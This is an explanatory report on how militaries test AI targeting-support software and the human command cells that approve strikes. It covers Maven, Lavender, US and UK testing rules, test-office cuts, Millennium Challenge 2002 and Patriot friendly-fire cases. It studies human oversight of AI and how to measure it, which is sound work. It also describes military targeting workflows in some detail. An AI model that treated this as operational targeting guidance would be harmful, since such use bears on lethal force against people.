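# Testing Accountability and the Chain of Command in Military AI Under Operational Pressure

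## What is being tested when a chain of command uses AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help choose what to attack. The software searches drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and other data, marks possible targets and recommends ways of striking them. People in a chain of command then accept or reject the recommendations. Authority and orders pass down this chain, and each person in it answers to the one above.

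Governments have promised that the chain of command will keep control of decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records that the states that joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon, have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command as saying during the 2026 war against Iran, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Checking whether the promise is kept means testing the people in the chain of command as well as the software.

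### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the recognised right to make or approve a given decision. Responsibility can mean either a person's duty for a task or their part in bringing about the result. Accountability means having to explain a decision afterwards and bear consequences for it.

Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, a chapter of a US handbook for officers, argue that responsibility, authority and accountability depend on one another. Nobody can owe a duty without the power and ability to carry it out, and the usual sign of a duty is that somebody expects a sanction for neglecting it. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a doctrine manual, repeats the argument and adds that commanders may delegate authority but stay accountable for the mission and for their subordinates' lives. They answer for what happens under their command "regardless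 of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". This rule is in tension with the condition about ability, because a commander can be accountable for a strike while having had little chance to judge it.

The Israeli military's use of Lavender, a database that scores people by how likely they are to pose a threat, may be a real instance in Gaza. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) excerpts a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and no requirement to examine the intelligence behind them. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, long enough to confirm that the target was male. On that account, officers had the authority to approve a strike, but in 20 seconds they could hardly take the precautions the laws of war require of them.

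The account is disputed. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports the Israeli military's reply that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) treats the two versions as partly compatible and sees the real issue as what happens after the machine's initial assessment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the three ideas are still separated, but higher in the chain of command, because a senior officer sets the threshold and a junior officer signs off on each target that meets it.

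### Software that advises

Lavender is an AI decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends options for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s and distinguishes two military uses. Some systems process intelligence, for example by translating and summarising intercepted speech. Others nominate targets, which Wood and colleagues consider more dangerous because people may leave the choice of whom to kill to the system or be swayed by how it presents a recommendation.

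The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user can select it, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that this sort of software shapes the choice before any person sees it. An analyst can reject an item on a ranked list but is less likely to notice what the software left off.

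People can go wrong with such advice in two ways. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because no alert came (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that should have been followed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew, under extreme stress, had overridden a combat system that, according to Kahn and colleagues, had identified the aircraft correctly. A test that rewards a crew simply for rejecting automated advice would miss that failure.

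### Testing software, an operator and a command cell

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities in bringing a system into service. Testing produces data on how the system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation assesses the data against stated criteria. The determination to field is the decision to put the system into use, made by weighing the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes this decision. A system can therefore enter service with known weaknesses if someone with the authority to accept them has done so.

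Military testers have traditionally worked in two stages, under detailed national rules. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the US Air Force's version. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification and contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. Those personnel can be one person or a whole staff, and the difference matters a great deal when testing a chain of command.

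A component test examines software alone. Testers feed it images whose contents they already know and count how many it labels correctly.

An operator test adds one person. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Recording the answers before and after the advice gave a direct measure of individual reliance. But the cadets had no superior waiting for their answer and no colleague who had already endorsed the target.

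A cell test examines the command cell, the small group of staff and commander who together produce a decision. The Scarlet Dragon exercises of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps come close to this in scale. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers and developers using Maven to practise the whole process, from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulation and later with live rounds. About 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. This is good evidence of efficiency, but it does not show how often the 20 would have caught a bad target, or who among them would have spoken up.

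There is reason to expect new behaviour at this level because, as Richard and colleagues point out, fielding an AI system that pursues goals over many steps changes who decides what, who exchanges information with whom and who knows what. Testers cannot see those changes by examining the software alone. Richard and colleagues also identify supervisability as one of the assumptions beneath established test practice. Supervisability is whether a person has the understanding, authority and time to stop a system from doing something unacceptable. They collected 240 documented practices but did not assess supervisability, because that requires experiments on people, which their collection did not include.

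### Sixty recommendations an hour

In a hypothetical cell, an intelligence analyst, a targeting officer, a legal adviser and a commander receive 60 recommendations an hour from their software. That rate is high but plausible. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about 42 an hour across the whole force. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

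A model analysing drone video finds a long vehicle beside a warehouse and labels it a rocket launcher, with 93 per cent confidence. The software links the vehicle to a radio message intercepted in the same district, ranks it fourth on a list of recommended targets and attaches an estimate of civilian harm. The vehicle is actually a rig for drilling wells, and the radio message is six hours old.

| Member | Sees | Can change | Can stop the strike |
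|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Video, intercepted message, software's label and confidence | The label and the notes on sources | Yes, by rejecting the label |
| Targeting officer | Accepted label, location, available weapons, estimate of civilian harm | Weapon, aim point and timing | Yes, by not sending it on |
| Legal adviser | Proposed strike and estimate; the intelligence behind them on request | Nothing directly; asks questions and advises | No |
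| Commander | One-screen summary with the earlier checks marked complete | Conditions of the strike; can ask for another option | Yes |

The analyst has the best chance of noticing the mistake because only the analyst has the video open. The clip is short and the shape is about right, so the analyst accepts the label. The targeting officer is working on a different problem, which is that the vehicle may drive off within eight minutes. That sets the decision window, the time between receiving a recommendation and the moment when a decision is no longer useful, so the officer picks an aircraft that is already overhead.

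The legal adviser could expose the error by asking how old the message is and what ties it to this vehicle. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, recalls asking such questions as a US Navy lawyer in a strike cell and finding that making analysts explain themselves exposed gaps in the intelligence. But Huntley also says that the lawyer neither approves nor vetoes targets. The commander alone decides, unless the expected civilian harm is high enough to require approval from further up the chain.

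The commander receives a map, a confidence figure and a row of completed checks. Probasco notes that Maven also tailors its screens and restricts data according to the user's role and clearance. There are good reasons for this, including secrecy. In the example, it means that the person with the most authority has the least evidence and must take a colleague's acceptance as a sign that the colleague checked carefully.

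The tempo makes this worse. At 60 recommendations an hour, a new one arrives every minute. If each member spends exactly one minute on each item, the cell keeps up, and an item takes four minutes to pass through. A legal adviser who spends five minutes on the drilling rig will find about five more items waiting, and can clear them only by giving later ones less than a minute each. Anyone who raises a doubt slows down three colleagues, a pressure that is absent when an operator is tested alone.

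### Why an accuracy score cannot settle it

Suppose that a component test finds the software right 95 per cent of the time. At 60 recommendations an hour, about three will be wrong. The number that the cell goes on to approve is

wrong approvals per hour = 60 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the software's accuracy and *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the cell stops. The component test estimates *a*. It contains no information about *c*, because nobody in the cell took part. With the same software, one cell might stop all three errors and another none.

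An evaluator also cannot assume that *c* stays constant when engineers improve *a*. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, software with 90 per cent accuracy makes six errors an hour, and an alert cell stops five and approves one. An upgrade to 95 per cent accuracy halves the errors to three, but the cell has come to trust the software and now stops only one. It therefore approves two errors an hour, one more than before the upgrade.

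An operator test helps estimate *c*, though less than it seems to. Suppose each of the three members who can stop a strike would catch half of all errors when working alone. If they check independently, one error in eight gets past all three, so the cell stops 87.5 per cent. If the second and third simply trust the first, the cell stops 50 per cent. If the first also checks less carefully, knowing that two others will look, the cell stops less than 50 per cent. The members' initial individual scores are the same in all three cases, so finding out how many errors the cell stops requires observing the group.

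Approval rates from real operations do not help much either. Richard and colleagues observe that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. If a commander approves 59 items out of 60, the software may be excellent, or the commander may have stopped reading the items before approving them.

A model's test score also covers only part of the decision to strike. A model can correctly identify a rocket launcher next to a crowded clinic, and a strike on it could still be unlawful. Formal estimates of civilian harm also have gaps. Huntley notes that the US method does not account for civilians who happen to pass through. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, so accuracy on test images may not carry over to the field.

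Testing the example cell means finding out whether the chain works under pressure and whether its members can fairly be held accountable for what they approve. The chain works if its members stop wrong recommendations and let right ones through while the decision is still useful.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that in 2019 a US ground commander called in an attack on a vehicle in Barisha, Syria, that Maven had detected and human observers had missed. Two men died and a third, who said they had been driving home from work, lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell what the commander saw or had time to check, so they cannot judge how much blame would be fair.

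Good results on one question do not guarantee good results on the other. A cell could stop the strike on the drilling rig by luck and keep no record of why, or keep a perfect record of four people approving something that none of them had time to examine. People still disagree about how much understanding and control a person needs before blame is fair, and measures that make a cell safer can make this harder to settle. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes how restricting what a human overseer may do can improve safety yet may undermine the moral responsibility the overseer was there to provide. For example, software that blocked every strike based on a message more than an hour old would have spared the drilling rig, whatever the commander thought of the target.

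## What do military rules require to be tested, and who does the testing?

The cell that approves a strike on the drilling rig could go wrong because of its software, one careless member or how four people pass work to one another. Military rules require detailed tests of software, training for its users and some measurement of how well a user works with it. But the main American rules set no separate test for the chain of command, even though they rely on commanders to keep control.

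### What states have promised

In 2019 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. They agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that such weapons should operate "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles are not legally binding and include no test of whether a particular chain of command is responsible.

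The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy directly addresses automation bias. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It commits them, politically but not legally, to train the personnel who use military AI or approve its use, including commanders as well as analysts, so that they understand its limits and are less likely to over-rely on it. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing of a system's safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. A state could meet both commitments by training its officers and testing its software, without ever checking whether those officers would catch a bad recommendation.

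NATO's members adopted six principles in 2021 that similarly place some requirements on people and others on the technology. People must be clearly responsible for AI, and the technology must be tested within defined uses.

### The American directive on weapons

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It was first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central requirement concerns a weapon's design, which must leave the people in charge of it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Without one, testers cannot measure whether a cell reaches the required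 level.

The directive sets separate requirements for the weapon and its users. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what the weapon can and cannot do. But training people doesn't test them, so a commander could complete the course and still approve the strike on the drilling rig with eight minutes left.

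The directive governs weapons, but the drilling rig reached the example cell through software that only recommends, so the directive may not apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. With such a definition, the directive might apply to the cell.

A chance to make that change came in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command". In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

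The memorandum's testing requirements cover the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems, but not the chain of command. Defence and intelligence leaders had 120 days to submit standard testing methods and create a curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do. The memorandum holds commanders accountable "at every level of command" in a passage about privacy, free speech and civil liberties, which does not mention strikes.

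### The manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, gives much more detail. It covers any software using AI that the Pentagon buys through its formal acquisition system, so it can apply to decision-support systems that the directive does not cover.

Many of the manual's requirements concern data. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and check it on a third, which they share with the testers. The manual also requires an independent set that the developers never see. This set must resemble real operations, include kinds of examples absent from the training data and allow for false or faulty inputs. For the model in the example cell, testers could include drilling rigs, cranes and other long vehicles, and the developers could not tune the model to those images.

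However, the faulty inputs go to the model. The manual does not require planted errors, which are wrong or incomplete AI outputs that testers insert to see whether anyone catches them. It also gives testers little help in deciding whether they have tested enough people. Its examples of what makes testing adequate are varied test data and a close match between the data and the place where the system will operate. A programme could meet both criteria by using thousands of images but testing only one well-rested crew.

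It also allows testers to combine real equipment, people in simulators and computer-controlled forces, so they can study human-machine teaming in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. Before relying on the simulation, testers must check that it represents the system and its environment faithfully, but they do not have to check whether it puts the staff under realistic pressure.

The manual's most important limit may be that it does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Pentagon intended to add them once testing procedures had matured. In the example cell, the manual would cover the vision model that mislabelled the drilling rig, but not a language model that summarised the intercepted message and left out its age.

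Generative AI is also the technology the Pentagon is trying to field fastest. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aimed to give users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also launched Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The manual's procedures do not cover any of the project's agents that rely on a language model.

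### Measures of the user

The manual requires each programme's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must examine how usable the system is, what instructions users receive, whether users can predict and interpret what it does, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators.

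An accuracy score does not measure how many wrong recommendations people stop. Reaction to unexpected behaviour comes closest to measuring this, but a mistake does not always look unexpected. A label of "rocket launcher" with 93 per cent confidence looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Researchers who study operators normally use "workload" to mean the demands on a person, but the manual defines it as how much work the system can handle. By the manual's definition, software that produces 60 recommendations an hour without slowing down does well, even if the four people reading them cannot keep up.

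Applied to the drilling rig, the measures would reveal more about the analyst than about the cell:

| Measure in the manual | What it could show about the analyst | What it would leave open about the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to interpret the system | Whether the analyst understands the 93 per cent figure | Whether the commander, who has only a summary, understands it too |
| Reaction to unexpected behaviour | Whether the analyst questions the label | Whether the analyst's doubt reaches the legal adviser |
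| Response time | How quickly the software answers the analyst | How long the cell takes to settle a doubt |
| Confidence between user and system | Whether the analyst trusts the label too much | Whether the officers trust one another's checks too much |

The manual requires an evaluation of "the human-machine team" and sets no limit on how many people a team contains, so an evaluator can extend these measures to a whole cell. But most of the measures refer to "the user", and none records how a group divides its work or who deferred to whom. The person who plans a test therefore decides whether it covers the cell.

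Testers must also evaluate a system against the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for the AI. "Traceable" mainly means that staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design, rather than that a decision can be traced to a person. The manual sets no measure for either principle and refers testers to a separate toolkit. A test team that wanted to examine how a cell allocates responsibility could cite the principles as its mandate but would have to look elsewhere for a method.

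The Pentagon also publishes guidebooks, which advise testers but do not bind them in the same way. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends examining human-machine teaming and calibrated trust during development, partly to avoid expensive redesign later. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability, which rules out both automation bias and algorithm aversion. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their role. As that role shrinks, testing the operator makes less sense, and the people left to test are those who decide to deploy the system.

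### Britain's rules

Britain's main rule is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its cover note commits the ministry to adopting AI quickly while assuring Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists responsibility as one of JSP 936's five principles, alongside human centricity, understanding, reliability and the mitigation of bias and harm.

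The ministry has put this into practice partly by giving each of its major organisations a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the principles, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This makes it easier to find the person who should have checked a system before it entered service, but it does not settle who is accountable when a commander acts on the system's advice.

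A practitioners' handbook that accompanies JSP 936 deals more directly with the people in the cell. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it sorts roles in AI projects into business, technical and user groups, and stresses that each should be represented so that testing reflects operational as well as technical concerns. An intelligence analyst is clearly a user, but it is harder to place a commander who never touches the software and receives only what three other people have passed on.

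The UK Ministry of Defence updated its general approach to testing in January 2026. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* describes testing as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform, and it refers to testing "military equipment" in conditions that represent operations. Those conditions could include a full staff working under time pressure. But the test would still be of the equipment, so an evaluator could report that the equipment performed well without reporting how the staff performed.

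### Who runs the tests

In the United States, the developer tests the system first, under a programme manager whose job is to deliver it. Each armed service has an operational test agency, separate from the office buying the system, that tests it next. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational tests of the most important programmes and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

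By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until operational testing is complete. This rule is less effective for an AI model because there is no production line to hold up.

The testers' independence is also limited in practice, because they depend on the programme manager, whose programme would suffer from a bad result. Under the Department of Defense manual, the test agencies must keep the independent data away from developers, but the programme manager helps to appoint the agent who maintains it. The manager also provides the testers' infrastructure and their access to the model.

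The problem is likely to be worse when the test covers people. A service's test agency can report that a contractor's software mislabels drilling rigs without embarrassing anyone in uniform. But if it reports that commanders approve whatever the software recommends, it is criticising officers of its own service, some of whom may outrank the testers. This is a reason to use an evaluator from outside the service, and the Pentagon's closest equivalent is the central test office.

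That office is now much smaller. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) put the promised saving at $300 million a year. The Pentagon also ended all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research organisation, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

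A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO expects effective oversight to be difficult if these shortages of staff and expertise continue.

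The cut also makes it harder to develop tests for AI. The same office wrote the manual and was due to extend it to generative AI. Devising a test for a new kind of software takes specialists with time to experiment, and the office lost staff and outside researchers within six months of the manual taking effect.

### Speed and independence

Supporters of faster fielding reasonably argue that commercial models improve so quickly that software may be out of use by the time a year-long test ends. Laboratory measures can also mislead. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, warns that technical measures may not correspond to performance in operations, and recommends that programme offices keep revising them with testers and operators. Supporters therefore see giving soldiers software early as a way to find out whether it works.

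Competition adds pressure to adopt AI quickly. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption while rivals deployed their own systems with little regard for human oversight. Hegseth's strategy goes further and accepts imperfect alignment (AI that does not fully do what its users intend) as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

Former officials disagree about how much the cuts matter. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), some said the Pentagon might get poorer second opinions, though safety might not suffer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials accepted that weapons might reach the forces sooner, but feared losing an independent check on them. The services and programme offices have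 reasons to want a system to pass, while an outside office has less to lose by reporting that it failed.

Users notice a frozen screen or a slow map at once, and developers can fix it within days, but users can't learn from a wrong approval they never discover. If the example cell destroys the drilling rig and records a destroyed rocket launcher, the strike counts as a success and nobody has a reason to change anything. Maven's part in the attack at Barisha became public only seven years later. An independent tester who has built the scenario knows from the start that the vehicle is a drilling rig, and so can count the mistake.

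Early use is therefore a reasonable way to improve screens, speed and reliability, but it doesn't reliably show how often a cell approves the wrong target. Even an independent, fully staffed test office could follow its own manual closely, test the software well and still learn little about the commander.

### What Congress may change

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on military AI as part of its annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the rules would require personnel to exercise appropriate human judgement and systems to let people supervise them, intervene and stop them. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also require the central test office to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed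 cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

The Senate provisions are not law. A House text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. It has sections on deputy directors for the test office, the availability of the office's annual reports and an alternative testing route for selected programmes.

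Two of the Senate committee's ideas would directly affect the chain of command. One is a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If staff reported bad recommendations that someone stopped just in time, the Pentagon would gain some of the feedback that ordinary use does not provide. The other is a duty to record the data and logic used to select a target. For the drilling rig, those records could show that the software relied on a message six hours old, but they would not show whether the commander knew this unless they also included what appeared on the commander's screen.

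## How can an exercise test decisions without scripting the outcome?

An exercise can give all four members of the example cell the drilling rig case, but it tests their decisions only if they are free to make wrong ones. Exercise staff often take that freedom away, usually because they have troops waiting or a timetable to keep.

### What a script can test

A scripted exercise follows a list of events and messages, called injects, that exercise staff introduce to make participants respond. The list gives each inject's timing, recipient and expected response. Controllers send the injects while playing everyone outside the participating unit, from higher headquarters to the enemy. If the unit does something unexpected, they send another message to steer it back.

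Suppose the scriptwriters expect the legal adviser to ask how old the intercepted message is. Nobody asks, and the commander is about to approve the strike. A controller playing higher headquarters calls to ask about the message, the cell cancels the strike, and the exercise continues on schedule. Observers have learned that the cell can cancel a strike correctly, but not whether it would have done so without the call.

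Scripts are still useful for checking procedures and equipment. During Millennium Challenge, a large American experiment in 2002, a commander flying across the country stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. That result is good evidence about the communications system, regardless of who won the simulated war.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

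The same experiment shows what a scripted exercise cannot test. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that a closely networked force with superior information could defeat an enemy quickly. It involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and used both live and simulated forces. It cost $250 million, according to *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002).

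Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the opposing force. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had promised free play, in which both sides choose their actions and nobody fixes the outcome in advance. When the American fleet entered the Gulf, Van Riper struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), the attack sank 19 simulated ships in perhaps ten minutes. Controllers refloated the fleet because real troops were waiting to practise a landing. They later forbade Van Riper to fire on the aircraft carrying those troops. Six days into the exercise, he stepped down as commander.

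Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public only recently (National Security Archive, 2024). In it, he goes through the constraints one at a time and rates how much each would affect an assessment of the ideas being tested.

| Constraint | Organisers' reason | Van Riper's rating of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| No independent reporters in the simulated news media | None recorded | Minor |
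| No attacks on American forces as they deployed before the start | Planners could not revise their orders in time | Moderate |
| No shooting down of an arriving aircraft | The computer handling deployments could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| No major attacks at night unless the Americans acted first | Too few staff to run the simulation around the clock | Significant |
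| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the fictional commander | Significant |
| Exercise director takes over the opposing force from 29 July | The landing had to go ahead | Very significant |

How much a constraint matters depends on the claim the exercise is meant to support. The missing reporters hardly affect a claim about missile defence. But the American side fired far more of one type of interceptor than it could have owned by 2007, when the scenario was set, and Van Riper wrote that "absolutely no conclusions should be drawn" from the interceptors' success.

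After 29 July, controllers increasingly worked backwards from the results they wanted. American surveillance could not find the opposing commander in the simulation, so staff scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Anyone who saw only the final result might have concluded that the surveillance had worked.

The organisers gave their defence at a Pentagon briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise, which measures a force against known standards. An experiment tests a hypothesis and has to reach the events that bear on it. The organisers had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so their force could not wait or land elsewhere, as a real force facing chemical weapons could have done.

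Kernan also cast doubt on the sinking of the fleet. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the simulated ships to match, which left the fleet within sight of the enemy. Staff had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept attacking commercial traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result beforehand, but regretted using the words "free play".

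Much of this is reasonable. It explains why controllers intervened and why the figure of 19 ships is a poor forecast of a real battle. But it cannot support a claim that the new ideas would defeat an enemy who was trying to win. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report, as Zenko quotes it, that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". Some of Kernan's colleagues told reporters that every major concept had been validated, but he was more cautious and held back two of the four main ones for more work.

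The most useful evidence about the chain of command came before the controllers took over. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experimentation, said that the organisers could see the attack coming while the American staff "had absolutely no idea". The American commander had sensed it, apparently from talking with other commanders. The staff had little excuse, because an American intelligence summary of 15 July, quoted in Van Riper's report, had already described flights consistent with training for a coordinated strike on a major ship. If a controller had telephoned to warn the staff, the exercise would not have revealed this failure.

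Cash also noticed that junior staff, linked by chat rooms, had begun settling matters that used to go up the chain. A two-star general might not know an issue had existed. Cash's instinct was that this was good, but the general would still be accountable for the decision.

Two members of the teams that had challenged the concepts later wrote *Six Rules for Wargaming* for War on the Rocks. It advises organisers against combining a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise, and against letting the people who developed an idea run the game or analyse its results. Under the latter rule, neither the software's developer nor the cell's own commander would take part in scoring a test of the example cell.

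### The Patriot shootdowns

A drill can mislead even when nobody interferes with it. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification system did not respond, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

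The operators followed their rules of engagement and their training, which had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that they were fully trained but that the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The training suited the threat it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriots fired on two of those aircraft, killing three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets.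 An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

Good scores would not have revealed the problem. In a hypothetical drill with 20 enemy missiles and no friendly aircraft, a crew that fires at everything scores 20 out of 20, and so does a crew that checks each target carefully. Adding five friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment would distinguish the two crews, because the first would shoot down all five.

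Better drills alone might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including overly broad criteria for identifying missiles. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft if they had seen the wider picture. A test in which headquarters always answers would have left out one of the conditions that led to the shootdown.

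### Fixed events, free responses

Organisers can avoid both kinds of failure by controlling what happens to the cell while leaving it free to decide how to respond. Millennium Challenge included a version of this. Kernan said organisers forced the American commander to plan a raid at short notice to see how he gathered intelligence and passed on orders, whether or not the raid succeeded.

ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop, recommends testing AI under conditions that match those of its use, for example through field exercises and wargames. It also warns that standard methods do not address uncertainty about who has control and responsibility. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) reports that the head of AI assurance at the Pentagon's AI office, speaking at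 a 2022 workshop, described a push to evaluate the quality of decisions and to replace one big final test with smaller, more frequent ones. Both documents set out aims but do not provide a design for an exercise.

Researchers who study team training use a method called event-based design, which could let an exercise test decisions without scripting the outcome. The illustration below shows how it might work for the example cell.

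The designers begin with a behaviour they can observe, such as whether anyone checks the age of the intelligence before the commander approves a strike. An observer can hear someone ask how old a message is or see someone open its source record, whereas "being careful" is too vague to observe.

The evaluators then build an event that calls for this behaviour. The software presents the six-hour-old message as current, but the analyst can open the source record and see the true time. At least one person in the cell must have the information, the authority and the time to catch the error. Otherwise a failure results from the design of the test, and the evaluators learn nothing about the people in it.

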